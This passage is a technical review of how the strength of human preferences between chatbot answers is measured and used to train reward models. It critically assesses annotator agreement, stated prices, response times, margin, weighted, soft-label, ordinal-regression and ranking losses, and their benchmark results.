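Wang and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. The raw votes have a kappa of 0.489. NVIDIA then keeps the three most similar votes on each pair and drops the pair if those three span more than two points, which removes 10% of pairs. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. Kappa is 0.843 after this filtering, and 0.878 if pairs whose votes average to zero are also removed. The raw figure is the better guide to how much people agree, because deleting disagreements is bound to raise kappa.

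The figure also combines which answer people prefer with how strongly they prefer it. Two people who slightly prefer opposite answers are two points apart on the scale, and so are two people who prefer the same answer when one calls it slightly better and the other calls it much better.

Other raw figures are lower. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2 when each preference is inferred from the difference between two helpfulness grades from 1 to 5. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read, cites earlier evidence that comparisons vary less between annotators than ratings do. The two HelpSteer2 figures are consistent with that, though their scales have different numbers of levels. But agreement can also be low when people compare answers directly. In MultiPref, where four people compare each pair and say whether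 the winner is slightly or significantly better, *Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.268.

Comparisons pick up differences that grades miss. When two HelpSteer2 responses have the same helpfulness grade, annotators still consistently prefer one of them in 45.5% of cases. The graded comparisons also fit the grades well overall, with a correlation of 0.90, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences go with a difference of 3 or 4 grades. However, annotators graded both responses just before comparing them and could have matched their comparisons to their grades, which makes this agreement weaker support.

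Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a stricter test on HelpSteer3, the successor data set. They held out one annotator's vote, took the pairs on which the remaining annotators agreed about the winner, and checked whether the held-out vote agreed too. It did in 96.35% of cases when the remaining annotators' average preference strength was low, and in 100% when that strength was medium or high.

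However, the 100% figure is guaranteed by NVIDIA's filter, which had already removed every pair whose votes spanned more than two points. If the two remaining votes are both 2, the third annotator could disagree about the winner only by voting −1 or lower, which is at least three points away, so the pair would have been removed. A dissenting vote can survive only when both remaining votes are 1. Testing whether strong labels predict agreement would require the unfiltered votes. Khorasani and colleagues say that their result doesn't establish equal spacing between the levels.

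Different groups of annotators may also put the thresholds in different places. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. The labels for general, scientific and programming tasks cluster near 2 and −2, while those for multilingual tasks cluster near 0, as they do in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three kinds of task, may have trained them to give firmer verdicts than the multilingual annotators, who worked for another company. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, since they came from ShareGPT, a collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2, and the programming prompts also came from ShareGPT. Until someone finds the cause, a developer who pools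 these labels can't assume that "better" means the same size of difference in all of them.

### Putting a price on the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum had labellers rank two responses to a prompt and then state their willingness to pay for the improvement, meaning the most they would happily spend to get the better response instead of the worse. Unlike a three-level scale, amounts of money have no top level. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on prompts from Arena and an Anthropic data set. Whitfill and Slocum estimated that naming a price added 6–10% to the time per item. Prices measure differences between responses, so they could support judgements such as "slightly better", "much better" and even "twice as big an improvement", but, like choices, they can't support the judgement that a response is "good".

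The prices look sensible in the examples that Whitfill and Slocum drew at random from the high and low ends. One labeller gave a price of 6.34 for replacing "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, with a proper answer to a question about data structures. The price for replacing a chatty definition of the nuclear family with a more formal one was 0.13. But a scale of "slightly" and "much" better would have separated these two pairs just as well.

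It is harder to tell whether the exact amounts mean anything. The data set pools two formats, one in money and one in which labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's values by the standard deviation of those values, which removes differences in wealth and units but also any real difference in how much the labellers cared. No two labellers valued the same item in the training data. On a small shared set, agreement was about 67%, but labellers earned bonuses for agreeing, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

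The labellers also didn't pay the prices they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite a common finding in experimental economics that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. The rescaling would cancel out exaggeration if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, but not if the amount depended on the topic. For example, a labeller might name a high price for safer medical advice to sound responsible, knowing they won't have to pay it. The labellers were also pricing answers to other people's questions, which most of them would never buy.

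Whitfill and Slocum treat a $5 improvement as five times as valuable as a $1 improvement, which assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. If it isn't, the error is probably small for improvements worth a few dollars. It could be large for an answer that prevents a death, where the price may reflect how much money the labeller has.

### Do prices contain more than choices?

Whitfill and Slocum's main check compares a policy trained on labellers' choices with one trained on their prices. The choice-trained policy used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. Each policy implicitly scores a response based on how much more probable training has made it. On held-out pairs, the price-trained policy's score gaps had a 55.92% lower mean squared error against the labellers' prices than the choice-trained policy's did.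 Whitfill and Slocum infer that the prices contain information that Bradley-Terry scores miss, because the two errors should have been similar if the prices had added only noise.

This comparison depends on the units. Suppose labellers value three improvements at 1, 2 and 3, and a model trained on choices gives gaps of 3, 6 and 9. The gaps are proportional to the labellers' values, but their mean squared error is about 18.7. A model that predicts a gap of 0 for every pair has an error of about 4.7, which is 75% lower, even though it can't distinguish small improvements from large ones.

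Whitfill and Slocum partly dealt with this by rescaling the prices before training so that their standard deviation matched that of Bradley-Terry scores. They describe no further step to fit the choice-based gaps to the prices, and matching the spread isn't enough. If two sets of gaps average zero, have the same spread and are unrelated, the mean squared difference between them is twice the variance. Predicting zero every time halves that error. Training on squared error pushes a model's predictions towards zero when the labels are noisy, so even uninformative prices could produce most of the reported reduction.

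The remaining few points could be a real signal. But policies that Whitfill and Slocum trained in these two ways favoured the labeller's choice on only 51.1% and 51.6% of held-out pairs, so probably neither tracked the prices closely. A fairer test would correlate the sizes of the predicted gaps with the prices, because a correlation doesn't change with the units. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure of this type, which is 0 for a model that has learned nothing about distances and 1 for one that has learned them perfectly.

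Whitfill and Slocum also treat the distribution of the prices as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because the prices bunch more tightly in the middle than a logistic distribution does and have thinner tails. However, the model assumes logistic noise only across repeated judgements of the same pair. It doesn't restrict how the true differences vary from pair to pair, which depends on the pairs the researchers collected. If every pair in a data set had a true gap of exactly 1, error-free prices would all be the same, and Bradley-Terry could still correctly predict how often people would choose the better answer. Testing the noise assumption would take many judgements of the same pair, but the training data contain only one judgement of each.

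The case against inferring strength from choices therefore still rests on the example of the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that stated prices measure strength accurately.

### Response time

Annotators may reveal how strong a preference is without being asked, because people tend to choose faster when they value two options very differently. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, built this into a model of 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts. In one version, a person's average time to compare two contracts is

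$$\text{average time} = e^{-c_2}\,e^{-c_1\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in value, between 0 and 1, $c_1$ measures how much a larger difference speeds the person up, and $c_2$ sets the person's general speed.

The last term makes times hard to compare between people. Suppose $c_1$ is 2 for everyone, and a quick person takes an average of 10 seconds to compare two equally good contracts while a slow person takes 30. When the difference between the contracts is 0.5, the quick person takes 3.7 seconds and the slow one 11. So a time of about 10 seconds can indicate a tie for the quick person but a large difference for the slow one.

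Decision time is also harder to interpret when people compare texts. Jiang and colleagues describe each contract by a set of criteria that people can scan quickly, but an annotator comparing two long chatbot answers may spend most of the time reading. Readers also slow down for reasons unrelated to a close decision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* describes an annotator whose attention settled on an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, which was in the response the annotator went on to choose.

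For these reasons, Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of response times within a group, such as one annotator's choices or texts of similar complexity. This is sensible, but it works only if response speed is linked to preference strength within each group. Their main tests of response time use simulated annotators, which are designed to have this link. Their main experiments on real text use agreement between annotators instead of response time.

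### When disagreement means a weak preference

Agreement between annotators indicates how strong a preference is if they share roughly the same values and differ only by occasional error. But annotators can also split because they have strong, opposite preferences. If four annotators vote 3, 3, −3 and −3, they all care a lot which answer wins. Yet their votes average zero and give neither answer a majority, just like votes of 1, 1, −1 and −1 from four people with weak preferences.

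Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. In small samples of disagreements that they examined by hand, differences in length or detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got answers of 356 and 53 words. Readers could firmly prefer either answer, depending on whether they want a buying guide or a quick opinion.

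The same level of agreement therefore means different things for different tasks. If graders disagree about a programming question with one correct answer, the error was probably hard to spot, and the better answer may be far better. If they disagree about a poem, it may be because their tastes differ. Comparing agreement only within one type of task reduces this problem, though tastes can still vary more over one poem than over another.

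If annotators record strength as well as direction, developers can use the votes to distinguish the two kinds of split, as long as they keep all the votes. NVIDIA's filter often discards some. For example, it reduces votes of 3, 3, 3 and −3 to three votes of 3, which makes the pair look unanimous. This filtering would hide most of the firm disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied, so they worked from the individual votes.

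### Asking the same person twice

One person sometimes gives conflicting answers to the same question, which differences in taste can't explain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such conflicts in scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the paper compared each annotator's scores for prompts that differed only in wording. About 71% of these comparisons were within 15 points, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. People did better at putting prompts in order. When one prompt was clearly more harmful than another, annotators scored it more than 15 points below the other in only 8% of comparisons.

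These are grades for single items, and comparing two answers might be easier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 74% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". This fits the idea that the labels reflect strength, but with so few comparisons a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The test also did not count whether people gave the same strength the second time.

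People can also choose one option but give the other a higher number. Ghafouri and colleagues cite work from 1971 on these preference reversals. Whitfill and Slocum prevent them within a pair by having labellers pick the winner before naming a price. The prices could still be inconsistent from one pair to the next, and Whitfill and Slocum don't report asking anyone to price the same pair twice.

These results only partly resolve the old worry. Raw agreement on the HelpSteer scale is well above chance, so people can often pick the better answer and roughly sort the gaps into small and large, and the labels "slightly better" and "much better" require only that. There is much weaker evidence that people can judge exactly how much better one answer is. A price of $4 may reliably indicate a bigger improvement than a price of 50 cents, but the improvement may not be eight times as big.

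Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency isn't random, which matters because a model trained on thousands of labels averages out much of the random kind. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly every prompt 100 will look both very consistent and very alert to harm.

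## Experiments that train reward models on degrees of preference

Annotators can often tell a slight improvement from a large one, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only which answer they preferred. Since 2023, researchers have changed the loss in several ways to include how strongly they preferred it. Most of their tests check only whether the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. A model can get better at that without learning how much better the answer is, so any claim that it predicts the strength of preferences more accurately needs separate evidence.

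### Margins, weights and soft labels

Meta's report on its language model, *Llama 2* (2023), describes annotators who chose one of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta wanted the scores of clearly different responses to be further apart, so it subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

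The margin is larger for stronger labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 3, 2, 1 and 0 as one set of margins that Meta tried. When the score gap equals the margin, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a gap of zero in training without a margin. On this approach, "much better" means higher on the reward scale by a number of units that the developer picks.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by a weight $w$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

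$$\text{loss} = -w\,\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

They point out that this weighting is like showing the model the stronger pairs more often, and that it doesn't assume any minimum gap. One "much better" label has the same effect as three "slightly better" labels on the same pair.

Soft labels replace the recorded choice with a probability $p$ that someone would make it:

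$$\text{loss} = -p\,\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}).$$

Afsharrad and colleagues trace this version to 2024 work on Apple's language models, and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values of $p$ for four levels of preference strength. The loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.9 for the strongest label and 0.6 for the weakest. Unlike the other two losses, this one penalises gaps that are too large. But it equates preference strength with choice frequency, assuming that "significantly better" means 95 people in 100 would choose that response.

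Suppose 100 similar pairs each contain a friendly answer and a formal one, and annotators prefer the friendly answer in 73 of them. For each of the three losses, the table gives the score gap that fits best if every label is "slightly better" and if every label is "much better".

| Loss | All "slightly better" | All "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
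| Weight of 1 or 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The margin widens the gap, but the scores no longer predict choices correctly, since a gap of 3.5 would normally mean that the friendly answer wins 97% of the time. The weight has no effect here because it multiplies both sides' votes by the same number. It would matter if the two sides' preferences differed in strength. If the 73 choices of the friendly answer were all "slightly better" and the 27 choices of the formal one were all "much better", the weighted votes would be 73 to 81, and the formal answer would get the higher score. Weights can also widen gaps when training includes regularization, though not in proportion to the weight. With a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the gap, tripling the weight from 1 to 3 raises the best gap for a single pair only from 1.2 to 1.9.

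Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people choose a label, and that developers must set the numbers by hand. *Tournesol* (2021), a paper on a project where volunteers compare videos, had already described a related problem with ratings from −1 to 1. If the rating multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss, a rating of zero makes the loss constant, so rating two videos as equally good has no more influence than not rating them. A weight of zero has the same drawback, but a soft label of 0.5 avoids it by pulling the two scores together.

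Some later work doesn't use human labels of preference strength. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets each margin from the reward model's own confidence, because human annotation is expensive. This may make training more effective, but it can't teach a model what people mean by "much better".

### Learning where "much better" begins

Afsharrad and colleagues replace the hand-picked numbers with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It works in four steps:

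1. The reward model scores both responses, and the software subtracts one score from the other to get a difference $s$.
2. Six thresholds divide the possible differences into seven bands, one for each HelpSteer label from "much worse" through "no difference" to "much better".
3. The method assumes that an annotator perceives $s$ plus some logistic noise and reports the band where the result falls. The probability of a label whose band runs from $a$ to $b$ is therefore $\sigma(b-s)-\sigma(a-s)$.
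4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the annotator actually gave. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to reduce it.

The thresholds correspond to the bounds that the degree account puts on "slightly" and "much", except that training learns them from the labels.

Suppose the first response scores 1.0 above the second, and the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

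| Label for the first response | Band | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Below −3 | 1.8% |
| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| No difference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
| Much better | Above 3 | 11.9% |

The loss is 1.4 if the annotator's label is "slightly better", 2.1 if it is "much better" and 4.0 if it is "much worse", so the label furthest from the predicted difference has the strongest effect on training. After a "much better" label, training would increase the predicted difference and lower the top threshold.

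A difference can be turned into a predicted label in two ways: by choosing the label whose band contains it, or by choosing the most probable label. In the example, a difference of 1.0 lies in the band for "slightly better", but "better" is the most probable label because its band is wider. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent, but they can give different labels, and so different accuracy figures.

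When labels record only which response is better, a single label can push the score gap towards infinity, because a wider gap always fits better. Ordinal regression prevents this for the middle labels. With these thresholds, a single "slightly better" label fits best at a gap of 1.0, the middle of its band. The band for "much better" still has no upper limit. In HelpSteer, that label covers both small factual errors and deadly ones, so a model can't learn from it which of the two should produce the larger gap.

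The thresholds need regularizing because training can otherwise keep lowering the loss by scaling up the scores and thresholds together. Suppose every difference already lies in the right band, and we multiply all the scores and thresholds by 10. In the example, the difference becomes 10 and the band for "slightly better" runs from 5 to 15. The noise stays the same size, so the probability of "slightly better" rises from 24.5% to 98.7%. The loss falls even though the ranking and labels are unchanged, and multiplying by 100 would lower it further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution is best in this situation, so they add a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. In their training runs, the thresholds kept growing when $\lambda$ was 0, settled quickly when it was 1, and moved in sudden jumps before settling when it was 0.1.

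Because of the penalty, a threshold's position depends partly on $\lambda$, so a threshold of 3 has no meaning on its own. The method can still sort gaps into small, medium and large, which is all that "slightly better" and "much better" require. It assumes that every annotator uses the same thresholds for every kind of prompt, but the HelpSteer3 labels suggest that different groups of annotators may use different ones.

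### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, avoids shared thresholds by using only the order of preference strengths within a group, such as one annotator's choices. The software puts the winner of each comparison first and ranks the comparisons from strongest preference to weakest. It then anchors the ranking by adding an imaginary comparison with a fixed gap of zero at the bottom.

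Take the condolence messages again, and suppose that one annotator prefers C to A strongly and A to B slightly. The ranking is then C over A, A over B, anchor. If the model's current gaps are 2 for C over A and 1 for A over B, the probability of this ranking is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0}} \times \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49.$$

Under the Plackett-Luce model, each fraction is the chance that the next comparison in the ranking comes first among those remaining. If the gaps were 1 for C over A and 2 for A over B, the ranking's probability would be only 0.22. Training makes the observed ranking more probable, so it tends to give stronger preferences larger gaps.

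The anchor teaches the model which answer won. Without it, adding the same amount to every gap would leave the probability unchanged, so the model could match the ranking with gaps of −1 and −2, scoring every loser above its winner. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to $e^{s}/(e^{s}+1)$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have strength information with ones that don't.

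Under this method, "much better" means only that the gap is larger than the gaps for weaker preferences in the same group. This modest assumption suits annotators who use the words differently, but it discards some information. If an annotator calls one pair "slightly better" and another "much better", the ranking is the same as if they had called them "better" and "much better".

### Gains in picking the winner

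Meta found that its margin improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on clearly different responses. The finished model gave the preferred response the higher score in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". A model trained only on which response was preferred would also be more accurate on clear cases, so this pattern isn't evidence that the model learned degrees of preference.

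Wang and colleagues compared losses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks where a reward model must score a good response above a worse one. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 91.5 with the ordinary loss, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with weights. When they started from a model already trained on grades for single answers, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. They conclude that weights make the best use of preference strength. Another possible explanation is that annotators are more likely to be right about the winner when they call it much better. Weights would then help by giving reliable labels more influence, even if the model learned nothing from the size of the gap.

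Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. They tested each on RewardBench and on a similar benchmark called RM-Bench, which makes twelve settings in all. Their best method was ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds, where the bounds for "better" mirror those for "worse". It came top in seven settings. A simpler loss won four:

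| Model and training data | Benchmark | Best simpler loss | Symmetric ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | Weights, 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | Soft labels, 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | Weights, 75.6% | 74.9% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench | Margins, 62.0% | 60.1% |

The "all-threshold" loss, another ordinal method, did best in the remaining setting. It adds a penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of the difference. As printed, its formula gives "no difference" and "slightly better" the same penalties. This may be a misprint, but if the software contains the same mistake, it could help explain why this loss usually did worse than the symmetric method.

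Averaged over the six combinations of model and data, symmetric ordinal regression beat each of the three simpler losses by about 2 to 5 points on RewardBench and 1 to 4 points on RM-Bench. Its average lead over whichever simpler loss did best in each setting was only about 0.2 points, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because picking the best of three results favours lucky ones. All the experiments used a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of any lead is luck. The main tables also omit the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

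In one experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted a share of the labels by moving them one level up or down at random, so that "better" became either "slightly better" or "much better". The RewardBench average was 84.3% with the original labels, 82.8% with a quarter of them moved, 80.8% with three quarters moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. Corrupting every label is very unlikely to improve the method, so differences of three or four points are probably due to chance. Several of the leads in the main results are no larger than that.

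They take the result as evidence that the method is robust. That is reasonable, because labels are equally likely to move up or down, and the changes would largely cancel out over many similar pairs. The result also suggests that RewardBench is a poor test of whether a model has learned degrees of preference. Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into "no difference" but never reverses the winner, and RewardBench measures only whether the model picks the winner.

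Kaufmann and colleagues ran a more careful experiment on MultiPref, repeating the training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30 random seeds. They ranked comparisons by three signals of preference strength, and at random as a control. The table shows the scores on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of the benchmark.

| Training method | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 52.6% |
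| ResponseRank, agreement between annotators | 55.6% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank, random order | 47.7% |

Agreement gave a clear gain of 3.0 points and matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, it required four people to judge each pair, while the ordinary method required one, so using fewer pairs doesn't mean less annotation. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried agreement as a soft label in the ordinary loss. This changed the score by at most half a point, which wasn't statistically significant, so the ranking itself seems to contribute to the gain.

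The gain from stated strength was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. This result is the most direct evidence about words of degree, because the ranking depends only on how much better each annotator called the winner. The agreement signal gained 3.0 points, but that gain can't be attributed to stated degrees alone. The signal counts a "slight" preference as half a "clear" one, but it also depends on how many of the four annotators chose the same response, so four "slight" preferences for one response get the same score, 0.5, as a three-to-one split of "clear" preferences. The test of stated strength by itself was weak, however, because annotators had only two levels to choose from, and "slight" was so much more common than "clear" that a third of the comparisons had no partner to be ranked against. Those comparisons provided only the choice of response.

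Response time did no better than random order. Kaufmann and colleagues think the recorded times may be misleading because they include time annotators spent on other questions and on writing justifications. The times were also much more closely related to text length than to agreement between annotators.

On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, part of ResponseRank's apparent gain did not come from strength information. After three passes through the data, the ordinary method scored 70.9% and ResponseRank with stated strength scored 73.9%. But ResponseRank scored 72.2% even with random rankings, and the ordinary method reached 74.2% when training stopped after two passes. ResponseRank's loss therefore seems to reduce overfitting even without useful strength information. Noisy strength values can still lower accuracy. When half of them were shuffled, ResponseRank with rankings of up to five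 comparisons did worse than the ordinary method on RewardBench 2. Rankings of only two comparisons were much less sensitive to this noise.

### Gains in predicting strength

The most direct test is to have a model predict the label that people gave. Afsharrad and colleagues did this on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, comparing ordinal regression with models that were trained on the simpler losses and given thresholds afterwards. The last row of the table shows the score for always predicting "no difference". It is based on Wang and colleagues' figures for HelpSteer2, where 22% of pairs have an average label of zero and 33% have "slightly better" in one direction or the other.

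| Method | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margins, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Weights, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Always "no difference" | about 22% | about 55% |

Ordinal regression beat the constant guess by about 8 points on exact labels and 17 points within one level, so it clearly learned something. Afsharrad and colleagues also conclude that a model must learn the thresholds and scores together. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because all three alternatives did worse than the constant guess. For these alternatives, they fitted the thresholds after training the reward models and used the same training pairs, where the gaps between a model's scores are often unusually large because it has partly memorized the answers. The margin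 model, for example, was within one level on 77.8% of training pairs but only 48.7% of test pairs. Fitting the thresholds to pairs that the reward model hadn't seen would have made the comparison fairer.

Accuracy on these labels also depends on both picking the right winner and predicting how much better it is. A model that always picked the right winner but always labelled it "slightly better" would get the exact label right for 33% of the pairs, more than ordinal regression did, and would be within one level on every pair except those labelled "much better". Researchers could test strength separately by taking only the pairs where a model picks the right winner and checking whether it predicts larger gaps for stronger labels, but the published figures don't include this.

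Afsharrad and colleagues report higher accuracy on HelpSteer3, with about 55% of predictions exactly right and 85% within one level. This doesn't contradict the HelpSteer2 results, since the datasets differ. The figures are also less impressive than they seem, because most kinds of task in HelpSteer3 have labels clustered around "better". A model that usually picks the winner could therefore do well by predicting "better" every time. In addition, the figures come from validation data that the researchers used to choose which version of the model to keep.

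Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the models' error margins, meaning how much higher a model scores the wrong response than the right one. On RewardBench, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.827, and the ordinal model made 282 with an average margin of 0.501. They present this 87% fall in average margin as evidence that the ordinal model's errors are much less severe.

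The two models' average error margins are on different scales. Ordinary training on one label per pair can widen score gaps without limit, while the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry scores by 7.6 would make the average error margins equal without changing any ranking. The worst errors were about 20 for the Bradley-Terry model and 2.5 for the ordinal model, about five times the average in both cases, so the worst mistakes look about equally bad relative to each model's own scale. A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical gap that the same model gives to pairs it ranks correctly.

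If we read the score gaps as probabilities, the fall in error margin means that the ordinal model is less overconfident when it is wrong. A gap of 3.8 in the wrong direction amounts to 98% confidence in the wrong answer, and a gap of 0.5 amounts to 62%. But a model that gave nearly every pair a tiny gap would also have small error margins, so the result doesn't show that the ordinal model gives larger gaps to stronger preferences. The fall in the number of errors from 433 to 282 doesn't depend on the units of the scores, but it shows only that the model picks the preferred response more often.

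Kaufmann and colleagues designed a measure that avoids the problem of units, which they call the Pearson Distance Correlation. It takes many random pairs of items and correlates the true distance between their values with the distance between the model's scores:

$$\text{PDC} = \operatorname{Corr}\big(\,|u(x)-u(x')|,\; |\hat{u}(x)-\hat{u}(x')|\,\big),$$

where $u$ is the true value and $\hat{u}$ is the model's score. Multiplying every score by 10 or adding 100 to it leaves the result unchanged. The measure also ignores which item comes out ahead, so a model that reversed every preference but kept the distances would get a perfect 1. It therefore has to be reported alongside ordinary accuracy.

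The measure requires known true values, so Kaufmann and colleagues created artificial data. Each item was a list of 20 random numbers, and a random neural network determined its value. They simulated response times that were shorter for larger differences in value, and divided the comparisons into groups with different average speeds, like fast and slow annotators. In one version, the simulated choices and times contained no errors. In two others, about 8% of choices were wrong and the times were noisy. "Drift-diffusion", the noisiest version, uses a psychological model in which evidence builds up until the person decides. The table gives averages over 100 runs with 50 training examples each.

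| Simulated data | PDC, ordinary | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Random errors | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched the ordinary method's results with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times reduced its distance correlation to between 0.23 and 0.27, so the improvement came from the times. When the researchers ranked fast and slow annotators' comparisons together instead of in separate groups, the correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, below that of the ordinary method. These results show that the method works when its main assumption, that people choose faster when they prefer something more strongly, is true by design.

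Kaufmann and colleagues also see the ordinary method's correlation of about 0.5 as evidence that reward models trained on plain choices learn something about distances. But the measure can't fully separate distance from order. Suppose four answers have true values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Those scores are just ranks, yet the distance correlation is 0.81, because answers that are far apart in rank also tend to be far apart in value. To show that the measure is independent of order, Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the sizes of the differences between pairs but kept their directions. But a model that gives each answer a single score can't produce that pattern. ResponseRank's higher correlations may therefore come partly from ordering the items better, which it also did. Comparing each result with the correlation produced by ranks alone would help separate the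 two effects.

Nobody knows the true values for real text, and the MultiPref experiments report only how often models pick the preferred response. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and treating its scores as the true values when testing models trained on less data. This would show whether a method reaches the same scores with less data, but not whether those scores match what people mean by "much better", because the scores would still come from choice frequencies.

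## Experiments that train reward models on absolute grades

Comparisons don't set the zero point of a scale, so a model could predict every "slightly better" and "much better" correctly and still not indicate whether an answer is good. Judgements of single answers can supply that zero point. Someone who approves an answer places it above a threshold, and with enough of these judgements we can estimate how far above or below the threshold each answer lies.

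### Approval as distance from a threshold

The simplest model of approval takes the Bradley-Terry formula and puts a threshold $\theta$ in place of the second answer:

$$P(\text{approve } x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_x-\theta)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{P(\text{approve } x)}{1-P(\text{approve } x)} = r_x-\theta.$$

Suppose a chatbot suggests two recipes for lentil soup, and 90% of annotators approve the mild one while 60% approve the hot one. The mild recipe's score is then log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 above the threshold, and the hot one's is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above it. The gap is 1.79, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will choose the mild recipe in 86% of direct comparisons.

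Adding 10 to both scores and to the threshold changes nothing, so developers can set the threshold to zero. A positive score then means that more than half of the annotators approve. A recipe and a condolence message that both score 2.20 each have 90% approval, which makes scores comparable across prompts in at least this respect. Annotators may hold the message to a stricter standard, but the standard for "good" also depends on what is being judged in ordinary speech. The new zero marks the point where annotators are evenly split rather than the absence of value, so the scale isn't a ratio scale, and a score five times as high doesn't make the mild recipe five times as good as the hot one.

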